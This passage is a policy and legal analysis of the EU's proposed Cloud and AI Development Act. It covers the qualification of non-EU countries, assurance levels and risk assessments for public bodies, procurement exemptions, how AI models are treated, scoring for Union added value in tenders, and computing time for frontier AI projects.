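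With a single authority in charge, a provider would apply once instead of 27 times and would not face conflicting decisions. But it could benefit from basing itself in a country with an understaffed or lenient authority. The 60-day review limits this risk only at the beginning, when the other countries know least about how the service performs. The Parliament and the Council could remove most of the remaining risk by letting authorities also refer disputes about existing recognitions to the Commission.

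### How a non-EU country could qualify

Article 18 would let the Commission name "associated third countries", whose companies could control a provider at level 3. A country would have to meet all six conditions:

- It has a relevant "adequacy decision", the Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough for transfers from the EU.
- It has no measures that let it use control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with the EU's Data Act.
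- It has no measures to make a provider interrupt or degrade a service, or apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
- It has no measures to impede the provider's supply of state-of-the-art technologies and services.
- It keeps its market open to EU cloud services.
- It gives EU cloud providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The first condition can be checked against the public record of adequacy decisions. The next three concern a country's laws, and the phrase "no measures in place" suggests that a legal power would count against the country even if its government had never used it. The text does not define "open" or "equivalent" in the last two conditions, so the Commission would have to judge what they mean.

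The condition on non-personal data also requires judgement. The Data Act accepts a foreign order for such data if the order is based on an international agreement. Without one, the foreign legal system has to offer certain protections, including requirements that orders be specific and proportionate and that a court can review them. A country could therefore have a law on access to cloud data and still qualify.

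The Commission "may" name a country that meets the conditions but would not have to. Article 18 sets no application procedure or deadline. A qualified majority of member states could block a decision in committee, while the Parliament would have no vote. If a country stopped meeting the conditions, the Commission would have to repeal, amend or suspend its decision. Article 18 provides no transition period for public bodies already using that country's providers.

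Naming a country would only make its companies eligible for an audit. A British-owned provider, for example, would still need EU citizens as staff. It also could not outsource technical support to a British-owned firm, because the exception for associated countries does not cover outsourced support.

### The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan

Switzerland has had an adequacy decision since 2000 and Japan since 2019. The UK also has one, as techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, notes in *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (WiredGov, 2026). Japan's decision was written for transfers to private businesses. This could matter because, under the proposal's recitals, the European Commission should check whether an adequacy decision covers the whole country and the processing involved in the cloud service.

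techUK wants the British government to make recognition a strategic priority, and also cites the UK's close security cooperation with the EU. That might help politically, but it is not one of the six conditions. British surveillance law could count against the UK. The Investigatory Powers Act lets the government issue "technical capability notices", which can require a company to remain able to remove encryption it has applied. The Commission would have to decide whether this power conflicts with the Data Act or is limited enough to be acceptable.

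All three countries have sanctions laws that can require their companies to stop serving certain customers. On a strict reading, such a law would fail the third condition wherever it went further than EU or national law allows. Switzerland probably has the easiest case, since it has adopted most EU sanctions against Russia. The UK and Japan keep their own lists, which overlap with the EU's but are not identical. The Commission could probably name either country only if it considered whether the country's sanctions could realistically disrupt a cloud service in the EU, rather than whether the legal power to do so exists.

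All three countries belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which is evidence of open public markets. The Commission would still need to check how far their commitments cover cloud contracts, and the proposal does not guarantee recognition to any of them.

### The United States

The United States has an adequacy decision too, under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but it covers only companies that have joined the framework. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) treats this decision as enough to meet the first condition. That is less certain under the recitals, because the Commission is specifically meant to check whether a decision is limited to certified organisations.

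The US also has a reasonable case on public contracts. Propp notes that foreign companies can qualify for the highest security level in FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. The Commission would still have to judge whether European providers have equivalent access in practice.

The conditions on foreign laws are much harder for the US to meet. A warrant under the CLOUD Act is specific and comes from a judge, so the Commission could conceivably find it compatible with the Data Act. Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act would be harder for the Commission to accept, because judges don't approve individual targets.

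US sanctions are probably the clearest obstacle. Propp thinks the condition on service disruption "could still block" American companies. In February 2025, the US government sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and American companies including Visa, Mastercard and Amazon cut them off. The US government therefore has the legal power to force such an interruption and has used it against people in the EU. If the Commission read the condition flexibly for the UK or Japan, it could cite this episode as a reason to treat the US differently.

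American export controls could also breach the condition on state-of-the-art technology. William Fry points to the sudden suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission presented CADA. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The same power could prevent an American-owned cloud provider from offering such models to its European customers.

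Pinsent Masons suggests that level 3 may require "ring-fenced or hybrid models" of cloud service. These could help an American-owned provider pass its audit if the Commission had named the United States, but they would not help the United States meet the six conditions. An EU-US agreement on access to electronic evidence might resolve part of the conflict over data, but it would leave American sanctions and export control laws in place. The two sides have negotiated on and off since 2019, and Propp reports that the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration.

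## Which public bodies must buy at which level

CADA would require almost every public body in the EU to buy cloud services at Union assurance level 1 or higher. Work that contributes to public order would need level 2, 3 or 4, and each member state would decide which one through a risk assessment under Article 29. A hospital or police force would have to follow its member state's assessment when buying a service under Article 30. The EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies would do their own assessments.

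### Which activities count as public order

Only activities in the fields listed in Article 29 could need more than level 1. Many of these fields are the sectors in the two annexes of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. Annex I includes energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and central government, and Annex II includes waste management, food production and research. Article 29 adds national security, internal security, external borders, defence, justice and law enforcement, most of which NIS2 leaves to the member states.

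An activity would have to belong to a listed field and also contribute to "the preservation of public order", a phrase that CADA does not define and critics dispute. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives event management, tourism marketing and general administration as examples of work that could stay at level 1, even though public administration is a NIS2 sector. Pension payments are harder to classify. A one-day delay would be an inconvenience, but a month-long failure could cause unrest, so two governments could reasonably classify them differently.

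The test applies to the public activity, not the supplier, although Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes it as covering cloud providers that contribute to public order. One provider could sell the same level 3 service to a police force that needs that level and a museum that doesn't.

The lists do not clearly cover some institutions. NIS2's definition of a public administration body excludes courts and parliaments. CADA covers courts by listing justice, but it does not mention parliaments, so a national parliament's email might need only level 1. CADA also borrows its definitions of public bodies from EU laws that generally exclude companies operating on commercial terms, so a state-owned electricity supplier that competes for customers would probably count as a private company under the act.

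### How a member state would choose the level

Each assessment would have to consider at least the following:

- how sensitive and critical the non-personal data are, and how much of them there is;
- how the public body processes personal data, and the risk to the people concerned;
- the risk that a foreign state or company gains access to the data in breach of EU law, and what that would do to public order;
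- the risk that the service is disrupted, and what that would do to public order.

Article 29 sets no weights for these factors, though they can justify different levels. A tax database holds much sensitive information but could probably be offline for a day without serious harm. An emergency dispatch system may hold less sensitive information, but it cannot stop for even ten minutes. Each assurance level combines protection against access with protection against disruption, so a state could not choose a high level for one and a lower level for the other. It would presumably have to pick the level that suits the more serious risk.

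The assessment would cover only activities that use the cloud or are going to. A police database on the force's own servers would not be covered until the force planned to move it to the cloud. Member states would also have to consider whether to spread an activity over several providers. Where the EU and a member state share a task, such as guarding the external border, they should consider assessing it together.

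The Commission would set the method and templates through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts after a vote by a committee of member states. It could require cloud providers to supply information for this purpose. The method would have to specify how states use the highest level for the most critical activities, "including, but not limited to, defence".

That instruction could mean all defence work or only the most critical part of it. Grosswald takes it to mean all defence work and treats level 4 as the tier for defence. But Agence Europe reports that when Henna Virkkunen presented the proposal, she associated defence with both levels 3 and 4, which she described as being for "extremely critical areas". The narrower reading seems more likely, since a defence ministry also runs less critical systems, such as payroll and a recruitment website.

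It is also unclear how far the method would bind member states. Under Article 29, a legal act would set out the method, but the European Commission calls it "guidance" in the recitals and expects it to leave some flexibility. States would have to report where they departed from the method, which suggests they could do so if they gave reasons.

### How many activities would need a high level

Recital 52 of the proposal says that most public services "would not require the highest levels of assurance". Levels 3 and 4 would be for "some specific cases". The European Commission estimates that level 1 would be enough for 70% of public-sector uses.

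That estimate came from three authorities representing about 200 public bodies in the most critical NIS2 sectors, out of roughly 6,400 NIS2 entities in the EU. Because these bodies do unusually critical work, the share of level 1 uses across the whole public sector could be higher than 70%. The Commission found the estimate broadly consistent with analyses in France, Poland and Italy, which already use risk assessments for their public-sector clouds.

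Still, the estimate is a guess about what 27 governments would decide, and Article 29 does not limit how many activities a state could place at the upper levels. One government might put all hospital data at level 3 because it fears blame after a leak, while another might choose level 2 to keep costs down and let American-owned providers compete.

### The Commission's power to overrule a state

Each member state would have to send its results to the Commission within three months of the assessment. If the Commission concluded that a level was not appropriate, or did not adequately address public-order concerns, it could set the level itself through an implementing act. "Not appropriate" could mean too high as well as too low, so the Commission could overrule a state that used level 4 to keep foreign companies out of ordinary contracts.

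This power has several gaps:

- It concerns the level "identified for the public sector activity". If a state left an activity off its list altogether, there would be no level to correct, and the state could argue that the Commission had no power to add one.
- The Commission would have no deadline. A hospital could finish moving to a level 2 service and then learn that it needed level 3.
- The EU's own institutions would not have to report their results, and nobody could overrule them.
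- Recital 85 describes the same power as one to adopt delegated acts, which the Parliament could veto. Under Article 29 itself, the Parliament would have no vote.

Inside Global Tech expects that countries could apply the levels very differently. A provider's recognition would be valid throughout the EU, but a level 2 service might be acceptable for hospitals in one country and not in another. This would bring back some of the fragmentation that the Commission cites as a reason for having an EU law. The Commission could reduce the differences by using its power to overrule states, if it had enough staff to review 27 sets of results every two years and was willing to confront governments over them.

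Article 29 does not require states to publish their results. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of a country's most critical systems would be useful to an attacker. But providers need to know roughly how much demand there will be at each level before they pay for audits and new data centres.

### What Article 30 would require of buyers

After the assessment, a public body would check whether its work was on the list. If so, it could buy only services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4; otherwise, it would need services recognised at level 1.

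Read literally, that wording would let a body buy at level 2 even if the assessment had assigned it level 4. The European Commission clearly intends something stricter, since recital 64 refers to "the appropriate level of assurance between levels 2 and 4". But recitals only help to interpret the articles, and a short amendment to Article 30 would remove the doubt.

Another ambiguity, with more money at stake, concerns bodies that do several kinds of work. Article 29 assigns levels to activities, but Article 30 places the duty on authorities "whose activities have been identified". A city that supplies drinking water might therefore need level 2 or higher only for its water system, or for everything it buys, including the software for its swimming pools. The first reading fits the impact assessment better, because the Commission's analysis counts uses and gives the example of a public water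 company with separate IT systems. The second reading would put far more than 30% of public-sector uses above level 1.

#### "Exclusive use"

Article 30 covers only cloud services that a public body buys for its "exclusive use". Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law-firm note, describes the level 1 minimum in the same terms. CADA does not define "exclusive use", but the phrase probably excludes services that a body buys for others, such as computing time that a regional agency passes on to start-ups.

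The phrase could also mean that no other customer shares the service. Most cloud customers share their provider's machines, so this reading would exempt a large part of the market and defeat the Commission's aim of a common baseline for the public sector.

It is harder to tell which level applies to joint purchases. Many countries have a central IT agency that buys for dozens of ministries. The paragraph on public-order work includes "entities acting on their behalf", but the paragraph on level 1 does not. A town that shared a ticketing platform with a private bus company might not have to use a recognised service.

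#### "Use" and "procure"

Public bodies without public-order work "shall use" level 1 services, while those with such work "shall only procure" services at the higher levels. Unlike the duty to use, the duty to procure applies only to new purchases and not to contracts that are already running.

Under this wording, a town library would have to stop using an unrecognised service on the day CADA began to apply. A police force could keep its unrecognised service until the contract ended, unless the risk assessment required it to move sooner. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended the stricter deadline for the library. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission reverses the verbs, requiring bodies to "procure" at level 1 and to "procure and use" at levels 2 to 4.

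### Moving to another service within 12 months

If a risk assessment required a public body to change its cloud service, the body would have to switch within a "reasonable transition period" of no more than 12 months. Technical difficulty, continuity of service and data portability could justify using most of that period but not exceeding it. Article 29 does not specify whether the 12 months start when the state completes the assessment or when the body learns the result. It also does not specify whether the same limit would apply after the Commission overruled a state.

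The 12-month limit is short for a large organisation that has built its systems around one provider's tools. Agence Europe reports that the Commission found the cost of such migrations hard to estimate. Bodies at level 1 would have no transition period, because the 12 months apply only to moves that follow from a risk assessment. The choice between "use" and "procure" therefore matters more for them.

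The Commission may expect slower progress. The financial statement attached to the proposal sets a target of having highly critical public uses running on sovereign services by 2035. If every public body kept to the 12-month limit, most would reach that target about five years earlier.

### Three ways out

A public body could buy an unrecognised service "on an exceptional basis and where duly justified" if at least one of these conditions applied:

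- No service in the public register can supply what it needs and there is no reasonable alternative, provided that the body did not cause this by drafting the tender too narrowly.
- It held a similar tender within the previous year and received no suitable offers or found no suitable participants.
- Following the rules would mean buying at disproportionate cost.

The body would decide for itself whether it met a condition. It would not need approval from a national authority or have to report its decision to one. CADA also sets no figure for disproportionate cost, so one city might accept a price 20% higher and another might refuse it.

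The exemption would remove the requirement completely. A ministry that found no level 3 service would not have to buy a level 2 service instead, and it could sign a contract of any length. Requiring the ministry to buy at the next level down, or to check the market again after two years, would keep the exemption useful without letting it become permanent.

Public bodies might rely heavily on the rule meant for exceptional cases at first, while the register is still nearly empty, and it would then cover a large share of purchases.

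Enforcement against buyers would be weak. CADA's fines apply to providers, and the new national authorities would enforce only the chapter on the assurance levels, which does not include Articles 29 and 30. A company that lost a contract to an unrecognised competitor could probably challenge the award under existing procurement law, but if every bidder was unrecognised, there might be nobody with a reason to complain. The Commission could also take the member state to court.

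### When the rules would apply

Under Article 48, CADA would enter into force 20 days after publication and begin to apply one year later. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have agreed to aim for a deal by the end of 2027. On that basis, the Commission expects the rules to take effect in early 2029.

| Step | Deadline in the text | Approximate date if the talks end on time |
|---|---|---|
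| Entry into force | 20th day after publication | Early 2028 |
| CADA applies and first risk assessments are due | One year after entry into force | Early 2029 |
| States send their results to the Commission | Three months after the assessment | Spring 2029 |
| Public bodies finish moving to new services | Up to 12 months | During 2030 |
| Second risk assessments | Every two years, or sooner if necessary | Early 2031 |

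The deadline in the second row is a problem because states would have to complete their assessments by the day the duty to carry them out began to apply. The Commission's power to set the method would start on the same day, so governments might have to finish before they knew which method to use. The deadline for designating data-centre zones is similarly flawed because it falls six months before CADA applies.

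In the financial statement, the Commission mentions "notable exceptions" for rules that need more time, but Article 48 contains none. Letting the Commission adopt the method as soon as CADA enters into force would solve most of the problem.

If a state were late with its assessment, even its defence ministry could legally buy at level 1 until the list was finished, because bodies whose activities "have not been identified" need only that level. Governments would therefore have little reason to hurry, but public bodies would risk signing a level 1 contract and having to leave it within a year. Inside Global Tech expects that some would postpone their move to the cloud until they knew their level.

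### Private companies

CADA would not require private companies to buy at any level. Under Article 31, companies in the sectors listed in Annex I of NIS2, such as banks, energy suppliers and private hospitals, "may" carry out similar assessments. They can already do this without a law, so the article's practical value is the guidance that the Commission could issue. Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen recommended such assessments to companies in NIS2 sectors.

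The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory through a delegated act, but it would have to consult the member states and show that specific circumstances justified this. Article 31 refers to all entities in Annex I. Inside Global Tech describes the provision as covering "essential entities", but that is a separate NIS2 category that depends partly on a company's size.

The delegated act could also specify the "risk mitigation measures" that companies would have to take. Article 31 neither lists nor limits these measures. The Commission might require a bank to keep a tested plan for leaving its cloud provider, or it might try to require the bank to use a level 3 service. Requiring a level 3 service would be a very large step without a new law, and companies could argue in court that such a basic choice belongs to the Parliament and the Council.

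The Commission expects public purchasing to influence the private market, even though private companies would not be compelled to follow the same rules. Recital 66 says that companies in regulated industries tend to copy public authorities' requirements, with "spillover effects" over time, but cites no evidence. This seems plausible for banks, which already have to examine their cloud suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and could use the public register to save work. A level 3 label would matter less to a food manufacturer unless the service were also good and reasonably priced.

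### A parks department, a hospital and a defence ministry

#### The parks department

A town's parks department that wants an online service for booking tennis courts and recording the condition of its trees would almost certainly need level 1. Parks are not in a NIS2 sector, and NIS2 covers local government only where a member state chooses to include it.

The department would look in the public register for a recognised booking service, or accept a small provider's own statement of conformity. It could explicitly ask for a service that kept data outside the EU, because the European Commission's level 1 criteria allow the buyer to waive the location rules. An American booking app with no EU subsidiary would still not qualify. The department could buy it only under an exemption, for instance if the cheapest recognised service cost several times as much.

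If the town also supplied drinking water and Article 30 applied to the whole authority, the department's booking service would need level 2, with an independent audit and support staff in the EU. Few companies would pay for an audit to sell a tennis booking service, so the town would probably claim an exemption.

#### The public hospital

Health is in Annex I of NIS2, so a member state would have to consider whether a hospital's activities contribute to public order. There is a strong case that patient records and emergency admissions do, because they involve large amounts of very sensitive data and a failure could delay urgent operations. There is almost no reason to think the canteen's ordering system does.

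The state could reasonably choose level 2 or level 3 for patient records. The hospital might be able to keep an American-owned provider at level 2, but probably not at level 3.

If the state chose level 3 in early 2029 and the hospital's contract with an American provider ran until 2032, the hospital would have about a year to leave. It might have to pay for ending the contract early, and it might find that no recognised provider could run its records software. The exemption would then let it buy an unrecognised service but would not lift the migration deadline. The hospital could therefore end up holding a new tender and returning to the same provider.

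A private hospital with the same kinds of patients and records could keep its current cloud provider. Its assessment would be voluntary unless the Commission used its power under Article 31. Treating public and private hospitals differently is hard to justify if the aim is to protect patients' data from foreign access. The distinction makes more sense as a limit on how far CADA interferes with private business.

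#### The defence ministry

The ministry's operational planning system is the clearest candidate for level 4. Its payroll might need level 2 or 3, because a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from a list of soldiers and their postings. A public recruitment website might not contribute to public order, although the applications submitted through it would need more protection.

Under recital 62, levels 3 and 4 should both allow secure hosting of EU classified information, and member states would decide how sensitive the information in a given service could be. A ministry could therefore use level 3 for some classified work and keep level 4 for systems where foreign control over software would be a serious danger.

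The Commission could have trouble overruling a member state on a military system. Under the EU treaties, national security remains each state's sole responsibility, and governments can withhold information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. CADA has no general exclusion for national security, so a dispute could end up before the EU's Court of Justice.

If no level 4 service existed for the planning system, the ministry could claim the exemption and buy at any level, or from an unrecognised provider. It could also run the system in its own data centre with its own staff. Article 30 would probably not apply then, even if the software came from an American company, because the ministry would not be buying a cloud service.

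## What the rules cover in AI, and the points for European content in tenders

CADA's assurance levels would apply to a public body's access to an AI system over the internet, but probably not to the AI system itself. Under recital 10 of the European Commission's proposal, a cloud service includes on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts and operates, but not "the AI system itself and its underlying model". The model is the trained part that turns a question into an answer, and the system is the product built around it, such as a chat assistant with a search tool and filters.

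The Commission's stated aims are broader than the rules. Article 1 lists a "sovereign cloud and artificial intelligence (AI) offer" among CADA's purposes, and the explanatory memorandum refers to "cloud and AI services" at the appropriate assurance level. But no article creates an assurance level for AI, and the Commission acknowledges that the EU's AI Act does not address sovereignty either.

Recital 10 also does not fully settle whether a chat assistant is a cloud service. Article 2 only refers to the definition in NIS2, under which a cloud service gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A supplier could argue that a chat assistant's customers pay for answers rather than computing resources. A post on Oxford Law Blogs describes a similar question under the Data Act. The Commission's January 2026 guidance on that law suggests that some online software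 falls outside its rules, such as music streaming, where the customer pays for music. According to the post, the same test leads to "a graduated picture" for generative AI. Recital 10 makes the supplier's argument much weaker under CADA, but putting the recital's wording into Article 2 would be safer.

### Three ways to buy a chat assistant

A ministry that wants an assistant to draft letters and summarise files could use a cloud service controlled by an American company, which runs the model while the ministry's staff log in. The service could reach level 1 if the company had an EU subsidiary and kept questions, answers and telemetry in the EU. Level 2 would be harder because the provider must be unable to hand over customer data, and the model normally needs questions in readable form to answer them.

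An EU-owned cloud provider could instead run the American company's model on its own servers under licence, if the American company were willing to supply a copy. This service could reach level 3 if recital 10 excludes the model. If the EU provider only forwarded questions to the American company's servers, that company would be a subcontractor with access to the ministry's data. The service could not reach level 3 in that case if the questions might contain sensitive information.

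The same EU provider could instead run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that result from training) so that anyone can download and run it. The provider's service could also reach level 3, whether the developer was American, Chinese or French.

| | American hosted service | American model on an EU-owned cloud | Open-weight model on the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
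| Who runs the model | The American company | The EU provider | The EU provider |
| Highest level within reach | 1, possibly 2 | 3, possibly 4 | 3, possibly 4 |
| What the developer could withdraw | The whole service | The licence and new versions | New versions only |

The licensed model and the open-weight model could have the same assurance level even though the ministry would depend much more on the developer of the licensed one. The US government could force an American developer to end a licence, much as it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. It would have far less power over weights that a European provider had already downloaded.

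The levels would also affect how a provider can use the ministry's questions. At level 1, no criterion bars the provider from training a model on them, so the ministry would have to rely on its contract and data protection law. The ban on using such data to train foreign AI systems would apply from level 2.

Under Annex III of the European Commission's proposal, auditors should request evidence that contracts rule out using the data for "service improvements or model or system enhancements". On that wording, a French provider could not use the ministry's questions to improve its own French model, although the criterion in Annex II would allow it. This would protect confidentiality but deprive European AI developers of useful data from some of their most demanding customers.

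### Whether level 4 could reach the model

At level 4, a provider has to show that no foreign company effectively controls the development of its software components. The proposal leaves unclear whether a model counts as a component. If it does, the licensed American model would keep the ministry's service at level 3.

Recital 10 is the best argument that the rule does not cover models. Auditors assess a cloud service, and if the model is not part of that service, they have no obvious reason to ask who develops it. CADA's definition of software also gives this reading some support. It comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as computer code, whereas a model consists almost entirely of numbers.

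But recital 10 concerns what counts as a cloud service, while the level 4 criterion concerns what a provider uses to deliver one. A database isn't a cloud service either, yet an American database would count as a component. The exclusion in recital 10 also covers the whole AI system, including the chat interface and other ordinary code, which is clearly software. Under Annex III, auditors should request "model or system cards" that give a model's name, version and training sources. They would use these to check what happens to customer data, so the request is only weak evidence that the model's origin matters.

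If level 4 does apply to models, a defence ministry would need one whose development no foreign company controls. An American open-weight model might qualify if the EU provider maintained its own version, as it could with open-source software. This would be harder than maintaining ordinary code, because engineers cannot read a model's weights to find and correct a fault as they can with a program, and a large improvement could require expensive retraining.

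If level 4 does not cover models, the ministry's planning system could use a Chinese model but not an American database. That would be hard to justify, since a flaw in the model could distort the advice officers receive.

A similar uncertainty affects levels 2 and 3, where a provider needs a migration plan for foreign software. If models do not count as software, the provider would not need a plan for losing access to the model, even though the assistant could not work without a model. The Parliament and the Council could settle these uncertainties by specifying in Annex II whether software components include AI models. They would also need to define "AI model", which CADA uses without defining.

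### What counts as Union added value

The origin of a model would matter under Article 32, which would require public bodies to consider "Union added value" when they compare certain bids. Unlike the assurance levels, added value would only earn a bidder extra points, and it would also apply to AI systems that a public body runs on its own servers. Buyers would assess how far:

- the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for instance by using software or hardware designed or made in the EU;
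- the bidder has integrated technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research, and uses standards, software or models developed there;
- the innovation needed for the service improves security of supply and helps develop a European cloud and AI ecosystem;
- the service runs on critical computing, storage and networking hardware designed or made in the EU, as far as the market and technical needs allow.

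Where European hardware is not feasible, foreign hardware could earn points if it improves security of supply, but Article 32 does not explain how a buyer should judge this. The supply-chain and hardware criteria also overlap, so a buyer would have to avoid counting a server made in the EU twice.

None of the criteria concerns who owns the bidder. An American company could earn points for processors made in Ireland or software written in Munich, while a European company that ran American software on American servers might earn very few. MLex reports the Commission's view that sovereignty depends on where technology was designed, developed and manufactured, not on the provider's nationality. That fits Article 32 well, but not levels 3 and 4, where foreign control generally rules a provider out.

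Inside Global Tech expects providers with research and manufacturing in the EU to have an advantage, which could encourage global companies to expand there. Article 32 limits that incentive by requiring the criteria to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, which under existing procurement law excludes a company's general policies. A new laboratory in Munich would therefore help a bidder only if the laboratory's work contributed to the service on offer.

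The other conditions are that the buyer must publish the criteria in advance, must not give itself unlimited freedom of choice and must keep the criteria "ancillary and not decisive" in the award.

### Which tenders would be affected

Article 32 requires buyers to assess added value in tenders for "innovative cloud computing services and AI systems". Recital 67 describes the same duty without the word "innovative". A ministry renewing ordinary file storage would have to assess added value under the recital but probably not under the article, which should prevail.

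CADA does not define "innovative", and the word could apply to cloud services alone or to AI systems as well. EU procurement law defines innovation as a new or significantly improved product, service or process. If buyers used that definition, they would have to decide whether a chat assistant that was new to them, but already common elsewhere, was innovative. Some would probably use the uncertainty to avoid the extra work.

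Eubelius reads the duty as applying to contracts of any value, so a small town buying a cheap AI tool might have to assess where the tool's hardware was made. The EU's own institutions might be exempt from it, because Article 32 refers only to contracting authorities, which CADA defines as national public bodies, while Article 30 explicitly includes Union entities. But in recital 45, the Commission expects the regulation to cover the institutions' purchases of cloud services and AI systems, so the omission may be a drafting mistake.

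### A scoring example

Article 32 does not set the number of points for added value. In recital 67, the Commission suggests that buyers "could consider" a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. A buyer could therefore give it 5 points, or try to justify 25. Agence Europe reports that added value would account for 15 points, which makes the suggestion sound firmer than it is.

Suppose a ministry follows the suggestion and divides the other 105 points between technical quality, with 65, and price, with 40. The lowest bid receives all 40 price points, and a more expensive bid receives fewer in proportion:

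price points = 40 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

Bidders A and B are equally good technically. Bidder A uses a European model and mostly European software, and scores 14 out of 15 for added value. Bidder B relies on American technology and scores 4.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €4 million | €3 million |
| Price points (of 40) | 30 | 40 |
| Technical quality (of 65) | 50 | 50 |
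| Union added value (of 15) | 14 | 4 |
| Total (of 120) | 94 | 94 |

A's 10-point lead exactly offsets a price one third higher than B's. If A cut its price to €3.9 million, it would win by less than one point, and the ministry would pay €900,000 more than B's price. Without the points for added value, B would instead win by about nine points.

The result depends heavily on how many points the buyer gives to price. Under this formula, the price difference that a lead can offset equals the lead divided by the price points minus the lead:

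| Price points (of 120) | Extra cost offset by a 10-point lead | Extra cost offset by a 15-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 33% | 60% |
| 60 | 20% | 33% |
| 80 | 14% | 23% |

A lead of 15 points is unlikely, because one bidder would need full marks and the other none. But even a 10-point lead could offset a much higher bid where price carries little weight. In a real tender, technical quality could matter more than either, since B would need only one extra quality point to break the tie at €4 million.

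### Whether 15 points would be "ancillary and not decisive"

Article 32 would be almost useless on a strict reading, where a criterion is decisive whenever it changes the winner, because any criterion that carries points can change the result of a close contest. In the example, the points for added value would break the rule on this reading as soon as A bid slightly less than €4 million.

A more reasonable reading is that the condition limits the criterion's overall importance. In recital 67, the Commission wants technical and financial criteria to keep their "primacy", and in the example those criteria carry seven times as many points. A bidder with a poor or very expensive service could not win on added value alone.

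The number of points available for added value can still understate its effect. If every bidder meets the technical requirements and scores between 48 and 52 of the 65 points for quality, quality separates them by at most 4 points. Added-value scores ranging from 4 to 14 would separate them by up to 10, and so would matter more than quality. A losing bidder could use such figures to challenge the award, and a court would have to decide what "not decisive" means.

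A limit on the extra cost would be clearer. Eubelius points out that the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which has its own "Buy European" criteria, presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. The one-third difference in the example would exceed that limit. CADA has an exemption for disproportionate cost, but it covers only the assurance levels. For 15 added-value points to offset a price difference of at most 25%, a buyer using this formula would have to give price at least 75 of the 120 points. Few buyers of complex AI systems would want to give price that much weight, so a separate limit would work better.

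Scoring would also be difficult. The Commission would set a common method for risk assessments, but Article 32 does not provide for one on added value, so the same bidder could receive 14 points in Lyon and 7 in Kraków for an identical service. Even the Commission had to publish a clarification after people questioned how it applied the sovereignty criteria in its own €180 million cloud tender, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. A town with one procurement officer would find it harder to trace the origin of a bidder's software, model and chips.

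### A quarter of purchases for innovative small companies

Article 33 would set each member state an objective of awarding at least 25% of its cloud and AI purchases to "innovative SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), with no penalty for falling short. Governments would have to explain in their national cloud and AI strategies how they planned to achieve this. They would also report every year on the number of contracts that SMEs won, their share of the total value and, where available, how many SMEs from other EU countries took part.

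In recital 68, the European Commission describes a much smaller objective than in Article 33, with 25% of "procurement innovation procedures" going to SMEs. Suppose a country spends €1 billion a year on cloud and AI, of which €40 million goes through such procedures. Article 33 would require it to aim for €250 million in contracts for innovative SMEs, while the recital's objective would amount to only €10 million, for SMEs of any kind. Article 33 also doesn't specify whether the 25% is by number of contracts or by value. A country could give small companies a quarter of its contracts while most of the money still went to a few large suppliers.

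CADA defines an SME by its size but does not define "innovative". The objective also does not require the company to be European or to use European technology. A small company that adapted an American AI service for local schools might count towards the objective, although its success would do little to reduce dependence. A large European provider such as Deutsche Telekom would not count, even if its service contained much more European technology.

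Article 33 suggests measures such as dividing large contracts into lots, consulting the market before a tender and writing contract clauses that suit small companies. These measures could help, but other parts of CADA might counteract them. Audits at levels 2 to 4 would be a greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for a hyperscaler, and joint purchasing through the Commission could produce contracts too large for small firms unless the Commission divided them into lots.

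### Computing time for frontier AI projects

Points for European models are useful only if bidders have good European models to offer. Articles 8 and 9 would support the development of such models by giving selected projects access to publicly funded computers. CADA defines frontier AI as models, or systems built on them, that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art".

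The Commission could recognise a "frontier AI priority project" after an open call. The project would have to develop or scale up frontier AI and be run by a legal entity eligible for EU funding. It would also have to involve at least three member states, which would have to pool computing time and other resources.

Annex I of the European Commission's proposal sets out work on the next generation of "multimodal" models, which handle different kinds of input such as text, images and sound. The Commission wants these models to reason better and be more capable of acting as agents, and it wants research into more efficient designs. In the main text, it singles out cybersecurity as an important use.

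Once the Commission recognised a project, the EU would have to at least match the total computing time that member states contributed. The EU's contribution would come from its share of EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers.

The EU would have to provide computing time to priority projects only as far as its share has capacity available, and recital 35 protects projects that already have computing time. CADA therefore guarantees no minimum amount. A priority project might receive too little to train a competitive model if member states contributed little or existing users had filled the machines. For industrial AI, physical AI (such as robots and self-driving vehicles) and public-sector AI, the EU and member states would only have to "endeavour" to provide enough computing time.

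Articles 8 and 9 also leave open who would own the resulting models and whether public bodies could use them. A developer could receive public computing time and then keep its model closed or sell it to a foreign company, unless the funding terms prevented this. Requiring developers to offer the models to European cloud providers on reasonable terms would tie this support more closely to the public purchasing rules.

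Under the Commission's timetable, these articles would not apply until early 2029. A project would have to approach the state of the art at that time, which could require much more computing power than governments expect when they negotiate the law.

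## The case for the rules: foreign control as a risk to data and service

The European Commission's central argument for CADA is that a foreign-controlled cloud provider can receive orders to hand over data or stop a service, and no EU court or government can overturn them. A foreign government could also threaten such an order in a dispute over trade or regulation. In recital 46 of the proposal, the Commission calls keeping control of data and infrastructure under EU and national law "an imperative policy objective".

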